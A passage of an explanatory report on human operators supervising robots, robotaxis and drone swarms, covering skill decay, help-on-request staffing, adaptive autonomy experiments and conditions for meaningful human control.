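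Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills may not apply to robot operators. They stress that hand-eye skills last if people learned them well, and their pilots had thousands of hours of flying experience. A robot operator who drove by hand for a week during training may have much less skill to retain. On the other hand, someone who supervises ten robots deals with stoppages far more often than a pilot deals with instrument failures.

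These studies compared people before and after a change in automation, or tested them long after it, and none varied neglect time. They therefore support the claim that some skills can deteriorate when a machine takes over the task that exercised them. This claim is weaker than the fifth premise.

### The vicious circle

When robots improve, the operator takes over less often, gets less practice and handles the next takeover worse. Casner told Inside Science, "The more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets." Takeovers become rarer still if the employer responds to poor takeovers by automating more, or if the operator starts to avoid manual control.

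Harm from failed takeovers can fall even as the operator loses skill, if takeovers become rare enough. Suppose an operator takes over 40 times a month and fails 5 percent of the time, or twice a month. Better robots reduce the number of takeovers to four a month, and the operator, now out of practice, fails at 20 percent of them. Failures still drop to 0.8 a month. They would exceed the original two only if the operator failed at more than half of the remaining takeovers.

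However, the remaining failures may be more serious, because the robots now handle the easy cases. If each failure does three times as much damage, 0.8 failures do as much damage as 2.4 of the old kind, and the improvement has increased the total damage. If the operator had stayed in practice and still failed only 5 percent of the time, the damage would have equaled that of 0.6 old failures.

Harder cases also make skill loss difficult to measure. An employer who sees the failure rate rise from 5 to 20 percent can't tell from the rate alone whether the operators have got worse or the takeovers have got harder. Testing operators on the same simulated rescue every few months would help the employer find out.

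People may also break the circle themselves. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with automation much better than themselves felt they contributed too little, and might intervene more than necessary. Such interventions can disrupt the robots' work, but they keep the operator in practice.

### Whether the old skills still matter

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it. An operator who used to keep track of the positions of a robot's four flippers can safely forget how if the robot now positions them reliably. Practising old skills also takes time that operators could spend learning to supervise. If a delivery robot can stop on the pavement and wait for a van, its operator may not need to be able to drive it.

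This argument is weaker when a failure leaves the software with no correct information. In Casner and colleagues' airspeed test, the readings all agreed but were wrong, so comparing them could not reveal the true speed. All but one of the pilots worked out what the problem was, yet all but one also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. The pilots still needed the old skill of flying safely without trusting the instruments, and many struggled with it.

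A similar failure could affect a robot inspecting a radioactive building, where nobody can go in to fetch it. If the robot's estimate of its own position has drifted, the map, the planned route and the distance to the exit will all be wrong in the same way, and the software may not detect a conflict. The operator has to notice that the camera shows a doorway where the map shows a wall, decide which to believe and drive the robot out by camera.

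One specialist could maintain the skill of steering for many operators, as the Reaper's runway crews did for landing. This works if the robot can wait for the specialist and the operator can at least recognise that something is wrong. There is therefore a stronger case for keeping every operator in practice at diagnosis than at steering.

Operators can also lose automation that still works. Progress cargo craft normally docked with Mir using an automatic system called Kurs. According to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*, Kurs became too expensive for Russia, which began to use an existing manual system instead. In June 1997, the cosmonaut Vasily Tsibliev was steering a Progress by remote control when it hit the station. He had last practised on a simulator about four months earlier, before his launch. Lack of practice is one possible cause of the collision. Another is the video image he was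 using, in which, according to NASA, he could hardly tell Mir from the clouds below it.

### Simulators, manual work and swarm training

A simulator can present failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on real robots. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators may help pilots maintain cognitive skills. Johannes and colleagues found that docking performance varied with the number of training tasks, which also suggests that practice matters. However, the better results on the International Space Station could have other causes, such as differences between the stations.

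The choice of exercises matters too. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result is a reason to vary the faults, so that a robot operator has to diagnose each one instead of recognising it from an earlier exercise.

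Scheduled manual work is the other obvious remedy. An hour a month would take up less than 1 percent of a full-time operator's hours, although the robot may work more slowly or get damaged. The operator also has to practise without the aid that normally replaces their judgement. Casner and colleagues doubt that hand-flying with a flight director keeps pilots' instrument-scanning skills sharp. By the same reasoning, an operator driving a robot along a path drawn by its planner would practise steering but use little judgement.

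Some skills need more frequent practice than others. US rules let pilots fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but they lose the right to fly on instruments, which is more mentally demanding, after only six months. Robot operators might likewise need to rehearse diagnosis more often than steering.

The Polish endoscopists had something close to scheduled manual work, since the AI was off on some days. If their skills really did decline and AI was the cause, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets out requirements for maintaining competence, but these are based on a formal consensus among experts, not on a trial of the curriculum.

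People who are new to a job can still acquire the skill when they learn with automation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The AI-trained group also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had taught them to search carefully. Six people are too few to rule out that the AI group was more talented. But the result suggests that trainee robot operators may learn a skill from software that points things out while they do the work, though probably not from software that does the work for them.

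Swarm operators need a different kind of training, because driving one robot does not teach them how 40 respond to a command. *On the importance of adaptive operator training in human-swarm interaction* (2020) proposes teaching swarm dynamics with software that adapts to the learner, using the example of neglect benevolence, the benefit of letting a swarm settle. It leaves testing whether such training is useful to future experiments. An experiment could let trainees give the same order after different waits and see how the swarm responds, then test whether they choose better moments to give orders to an unfamiliar swarm than untrained operators do.

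## Continuous monitoring, help on request and changing levels of autonomy

The way an employer organises the job partly determines how much an operator has to know about the robots and how much practice the operator gets. The operator can watch the robots all the time, wait for an alarm or a help request from a robot, or take control at intervals as the robots' level of autonomy changes.

### Three ways to involve the operator

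Suppose six robots deliver medicines in a hospital, and a trolley is blocking a corridor on one robot's route. An operator who watches continuously may see the trolley before the robot reaches it. An operator who helps only on request may be filling in a form when the robot stops and sends a request, and then has to find out where it is, what it is carrying and why it stopped. An operator who takes over each robot for a few minutes every hour may have recently driven one down that corridor and remember another way round.

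| Arrangement | What it demands of the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Constant awareness of every robot | Attention fades, and the operator can only look at one robot at a time |
| Help on request | Little awareness between calls, then quick understanding of one robot | A robot that does not know it is in trouble does not call |
| Periodic control | Awareness of each robot, refreshed whenever the operator takes over | Taking over and handing back cost time, and the knowledge goes out of date in between |

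An employer can combine these approaches. The operator might watch the robots near the emergency department, wait for calls from the rest, and occasionally drive each one, which would also give the operator some manual practice.

### What people look at when they watch two robots

Continuous monitoring only works if the operator looks at the right robot at the right time. *Attune* tracked the eyes of 12 people with no operator training as they each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two household robots, with three camera views of each robot. The robots worked in a kitchen or a living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

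To find out what attracted people's attention, the researchers divided the share of switches to a robot that happened during an activity by the share of time the robot spent on that activity. If a robot spent 10 percent of its time gripping things, but 20 percent of the switches to it happened then, gripping would score 2. Precise arm and hand movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

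People looked at inactive robots less than expected. One participant felt bored when a robot got stuck and started paying attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. This is a problem for continuous monitoring because a robot that has stopped may need help, while one busy with a delicate task may be managing well. Even an operator who watches all the time could benefit from an alert when a robot stops moving.

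People who watched the same scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the three groups scored between 0.54 and 0.70, while all 12 people together scored 0.24. *Attune* proposes recording each operator's habits before deployment so that designers can adjust the robots' behaviour to them. But each person watched only one pair of recordings, so the differences between people could come from what they saw rather than from their habits.

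The participants also could not intervene, and the researchers had asked them to talk to the robots to stay engaged. An operator who has to rescue a stuck robot would have more reason to look at it.

### How much awareness is enough

Nobody can know everything about six robots all the time, and it is doubtful that anyone needs to. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, object to the common assumption that the best operator is the one who knows the most. They interviewed 16 people who worked repeatedly with robots in jobs such as search and rescue, apple picking, mine inspection and aircraft manufacturing. From the interviews, they developed a framework that compares the awareness an operator has with the awareness the job requires at that moment. The two can differ in five ways:

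- latency, when the operator notices too late that a robot needs help;
- loss, when the operator never notices;
- inaccuracy, when the operator believes something false;
- incompleteness, when the operator knows only part of what matters;
- excess, when the operator spends effort on knowing more than the job requires.

All 16 said that the required level changes during a mission. It rises when the ground is difficult, a robot or a bystander is in danger, time is short or there are more robots. It falls when robots are reliable, and often as the mission goes on and the operator learns what to expect.

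Several of the reported incidents show why false beliefs about a robot can be worse than ignorance: they can lead people to intervene when it would be better to leave the robot alone. In one, a robot was slowly climbing a rocky slope when the operator, who could not judge the slope from the screen, took over and forced it upwards. The robot rolled over and broke the drone on its back. In another, a worker thought that a robot was broken because it was not moving, when it was planning. The worker's interference disrupted the manufacturing process.

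The interviewees wanted an overview of the mission at all times, but details only about robots that were not behaving as expected. Many kept up this overview by regularly scanning the screens and asking themselves how long it had been since they last looked at each robot. This habit takes training, and remembering to do it adds to the operator's work.

The objection is right but hard to apply. An operator can safely ignore a robot crossing a flat yard but not one heading for a ditch, and needs to know something about the ground to tell the two apart. How much the operator needs to know is often clear only after something has gone wrong. Senaratne and colleagues suggest that software could estimate this from factors such as task difficulty and the number of robots, and could track the operator's gaze to estimate what the operator already knows. They have not yet built or tested such a system.

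The interviews are good evidence that these mismatches occur, but not of how common they are. People can only report failures they eventually noticed. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering, so they probably understood their robots better than most operators would. No interviewee gave a specific example of excess awareness, which makes it the least well-supported of the five mismatches.

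### What help on request depends on

Help on request works only if the robot can recognise that it is in trouble. Some signs are easy to detect, such as wheels that turn while the robot stays still, but others require the robot to judge its own limits. Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees wanted robots to ask, for instance, whether to try again after failing to cross a piece of ground, or whether it was safe to approach something that looked hazardous. Such requests also help the operator catch up by explaining what the robot has tried and what decision it needs.

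The robot must also be able to wait safely. A delivery robot can usually stop at the side of a pavement, but a drone with five minutes of battery left cannot hover for ten minutes, and a car should not stop on a railway crossing. Whether waiting is safe therefore depends on both the kind of robot and where it is. One solution the interviewees suggested is for a robot to ask for help and do other useful work until it gets an answer.

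Finally, enough operators must be available when several robots call at once. Suppose 60 robots each ask for help once every two hours, and each call takes a minute. That is 30 minutes of work an hour, so a single operator is busy half the time. If a power cut stops the lifts and 30 robots call together, the last one waits 29 minutes. With five operators it would wait five minutes, but each operator would be busy only 10 percent of the time on an ordinary day.

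An employer who staffs for the average hour will therefore have too few operators in the busiest one. Reserve staff can help, as can software that recognises when requests share a cause and lets the operator answer them all at once, for example by telling every robot to treat all lifts as closed.

Operators can also attend to robots one at a time, in order of danger. One interviewee warned that switching back and forth between two robots in critical places can lead to losing both. The interviewee's solution was to stop one robot, or give it something harmless to do, and deal with the other first.

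### Robotaxis, delivery robots and drones

Robotaxi companies use help on request on public roads. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, or fewer counting only the cars on the road.

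Cruise, a former competitor, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, an assistant with 20 cars would have been busy for roughly 40 to 80 percent of the time. The upper end of this range exceeds the 70 percent at which Cummings and Mitchell reported that performance suffers.

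The companies reported these figures themselves. The figures leave out other people who keep the cars running, such as the crews who collect stranded vehicles, so they are not the number of cars per employee.

When many robots ask for help at once, operators can fall behind, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that this is right. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Each car was right to stop when it was uncertain, but stopping caused problems because many cars did it on streets that were already crowded.

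Delivery robots on pavements have an easier problem because they are light and slow. But a robot that waits at a dropped kerb may still block someone in a wheelchair, and it may not recognise this as a reason to call an operator.

Official rules differ in what they require of the person in charge. German law has provided for help on request since 2021. It requires a driverless vehicle to be able to bring itself to a state of minimal risk and to have a human "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres or switch it off remotely. The standard US rules for small drones forbid one person to fly more than one at a time, so a company that wants one pilot to supervise a fleet needs special permission.

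### Robots that are wrong without knowing it

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the limits of help on request. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but the software failed to identify this case as an exception.

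More assistants would not have solved this problem, because the car acted on its mistake without requesting help. An operator watching at the time might have seen what had happened, but would have had only seconds to stop the car.

A missing measurement can be less dangerous than a wrong one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of ethical questions about drone swarms in disaster response, cites tests in which drones estimated people's heart rates from the air. The drones failed to produce a reading in a third of recordings, and their overall error was 14.3 beats per minute. Software can flag a missing reading for a person to check, but a reading of 75 for someone whose heart rate is 90 looks the same as a correct one.

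As robots improve, unreported errors may become a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a fleet has 100 problems a month and recognises 90 of them. Engineers learn about those 90 from the calls for help, so they fix most of them, but they fix only a few of the others:

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the robots report | 90 | 10 |
| Problems the robots do not recognise | 10 | 8 |
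| Share of problems that go unreported | 10% | 44% |

The improved fleet is much safer overall, but the number of hidden problems has hardly changed. The operator now receives ten calls a month instead of 90, so the robots seem nine times as reliable. An operator who judges them by how rarely they call will trust them too much.

Help on request therefore needs checks that do not depend on the robot's own judgement. A separate program could raise an alarm when a robot takes twice as long as usual to reach its destination. A fixed gas detector could check a patrol robot's readings. The operator could inspect a few randomly chosen robots each hour, including some that report no trouble. Each of these checks would catch only some errors. For example, a robot that delivers the wrong medicine on time would pass the first one.

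### Who changes the level of autonomy

Under flexible autonomy, a robot's level of autonomy changes during the work. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, distinguish three kinds of system by who makes the change:

| System | Who switches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | The operator | Deciding when to switch adds to the operator's work |
| Adaptive | The software | The operator loses authority and may not expect the change |
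| Mixed-initiative | Either | The two can disagree |

A swarm's autonomy is how much the operator lets it do without approval, which may be more or less than it is able to do. A swarm that can map a building without help but has to wait for approval at every door wastes the operator's time. One that is allowed to act beyond its ability is likely to make mistakes that nobody corrects. The best level of autonomy can change within minutes, for instance when smoke makes the robots' cameras unreliable.

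If the software changes the level of autonomy itself, it needs a signal for when to do so. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list several. The software can respond to an event, such as an attack, but this doesn't take into account how well the operator is coping. It can measure the operator's performance, but this may take from tens of seconds to many minutes. Physical signs such as heart rate respond faster, but in 2007 nobody had shown that they worked reliably in the field. The software can also use a model that predicts when operators in general will struggle, but the model may be wrong about a particular person. Finally, it can combine several of these methods.

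They describe the choice between having the operator or the software change the level of autonomy as a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. As a starting point, they recommend that the software ask permission, or announce a change and give the operator a chance to refuse, except in emergencies when a fast response protects the crew.

Sharing the decision does not necessarily remove the trade-off. Two of Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees had used a search robot whose level of autonomy either they or the robot could change. They had to notice when the robot switched and judge whether the switch was right. When one of them disagreed with the robot, they "fought for control", switching back and forth between manual steering and autonomy. More autonomy usually lowered the awareness an operator needed, but with this robot it sometimes raised it.

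### Switches by people and by robots

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compares letting the operator decide when to change the robot's level of autonomy with letting the robot decide. Participants guided a robot around a simulated office while doing a second task. They steered the robot at the low level of autonomy and monitored it from a distance at the high level.

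People completed the task more efficiently and reported less workload when the robot decided than when they decided themselves, but they had poorer situational awareness. One likely explanation is that people have to watch a robot to decide when to take over from it. Watching takes effort but keeps them informed, so leaving the decision to the robot reduces both their workload and their awareness.

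The experiment measured how aware people felt, so freeze tests of what they knew might give a different result. It also involved only one robot. With ten robots, operators might not have time to watch each one closely enough to choose a good moment to switch, and their advantage in awareness could disappear.

Switching by software did better in an earlier experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe. People supervised a drone and a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for changes. One group had no help, and a second had software that always identified the drone's targets. For a third group, the software took over this task only if a person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

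People noticed more changes with either kind of help than without it, and they noticed the most when the help depended on their performance. Their answers to questions about enemy threats followed the same pattern. Both kinds of help also reduced workload.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. In the office, the robot took over steering, which had kept people informed about the robot. In the military simulation, the software took over target identification, which had drawn attention away from the map. The military experiment compared automatic switching with permanent help and no help, but not with switching by the operator. It therefore supports helping people when they need it, but does not show who should decide when that is.

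### A system that responds to workload

In *SAHRTA*, Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) describe a system they built that uses physical signs to decide when to help. They tested it on a set of tasks developed by NASA, without real robots. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reset lights and gauges, kept fuel tanks at the right level and answered radio messages. The tasks were at separate workstations, so participants had to walk between them.

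As with the OFFSET commanders, software used body-worn sensors to estimate each person's workload every five seconds. It also predicted how well they would be performing a minute later, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then applied two rules:

- if predicted performance fell below 0.70, or three estimates in a row showed overload, it took over the tasks the person was not working on;
- if predicted performance rose above 0.85, or three estimates in a row showed underload, it handed the tasks back.

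The gap between 0.70 and 0.85 keeps the software from switching too often. With a single limit of 0.70, a prediction that wavered between 0.69 and 0.71 would make the software take a task and return it every few seconds. Waiting for three workload estimates has a similar purpose. Heard and colleagues warn that frequent switching can itself increase workload, because the person has to keep working out which tasks are theirs. But if the software reconsidered only every five minutes, someone could remain overloaded for that long.

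The system could also change how it communicated, for example by using a sound instead of a light when the person's eyes were busy, or by letting them answer radio messages by voice instead of with a mouse. These were the results in the busiest periods:

| | No adaptation | Takes over tasks | Changes communication | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
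| Lights and gauges reset in time | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time with fuel at the right level | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

When the system adapted, people also rated their workload in these periods lower, at 15.2 compared with 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30. Their ratings of the whole session hardly differed. The system was meant to raise workload in the quiet periods, but it did not, because it had little work to hand back.

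The results are encouraging, but there are several reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Only 18 people took part. Ten had no adaptation, and the other eight each tried two of the three versions, so only four people tried each version in the middle columns. The overall score averages only the tasks a person was doing at the time, so it changes when the software takes over a task. The software also treated whatever people said as correct, which made the voice control unrealistically good and may explain part of the benefit of changing how the system communicated.

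Doing both worked less well than doing either alone, which is also odd. With so few participants this may be chance, but it could mean that two kinds of change at once are harder to follow.

Longo warns that an employer could use physiological data collected to prevent overload to rank or discipline staff, and that employees may not feel free to refuse monitoring. Software trained on typical people may also misread operators whose attention or stress responses are unusual, and take work away from them when they are coping well. An employer could reduce these risks by deleting the data after each shift and letting operators see and reject each proposed change in autonomy. However, reviewing these changes would bring back some of the decisions that automatic switching was meant to remove.

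### When human control of a swarm is more than nominal

Nobody can direct every movement of 40 drones, and Longo argues that meaningful human control does not require it. While drones search a flooded town, software can plan their routes and keep them from colliding, as long as people decide what the mission is for, where the drones may go and whom to rescue first.

The philosophical account that Longo draws on sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the swarm to respond to relevant facts and to people's reasons for the mission. If the commander learns that a nursing home is flooding and changes the priorities, the drones must change what they do. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects. Longo also discusses a third condition from other researchers, contestability,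 which means that people can challenge what the system does. An operator should be able to reject a drone's classification of a house as empty, and residents should have some way to report that it was wrong.

Longo cites research according to which effective oversight requires the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Someone who is a supervisor on paper may meet none of these conditions, or only some of them. For example, an operator may be able to stop the drones but not know what they are doing, or may see a mistake but have no way to stop it.

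An "approve" button gives operators control only if they have time to check what they are approving. Suppose a swarm asks its operator to confirm 60 classifications an hour, and checking each one properly takes two minutes. The operator can check at most half of them, and has to approve the rest on trust or leave them waiting. The Patriot operators who had 15 seconds to veto a launch were in a similar position. To give the swarm's operator enough time, the designer has to reduce the number of decisions, add people or let the drones wait.

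The conditions can be turned into practical tests for the flood mission:

| Question | Control is mostly nominal if | Control is more substantial if |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator understand the decision? | The screen shows a house as "empty" | It also shows the image, its age and how uncertain the software is |
| Can the operator change the outcome? | The drones have left before the operator can answer | They stay nearby, or can return, until someone has checked |
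| Do the drones respond to new reasons? | They finish the old plan first | They reorder the search when priorities change |
| Can someone answer for the result? | The log records only who pressed "approve" | It also records what that person knew and who set the rules |

The last question matters because the person nearest to the machine may be blamed for failures that began elsewhere. Longo calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If an engineer chose a display that hid uncertainty and a manager assigned too many drones, an inquiry that looks only at the operator's last click will miss the causes that the organisation could correct.

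These conditions come from philosophy, law and a selective review of other research, not from an experiment showing that swarms that meet them make fewer mistakes. Meeting them also slows the search, because drones that wait for a person cover less ground, and in a flood someone could die because of the delay. There is a good case for accepting the delay when the decision is to stop looking for survivors in a building, but a much weaker one when the decision is which street to photograph next.
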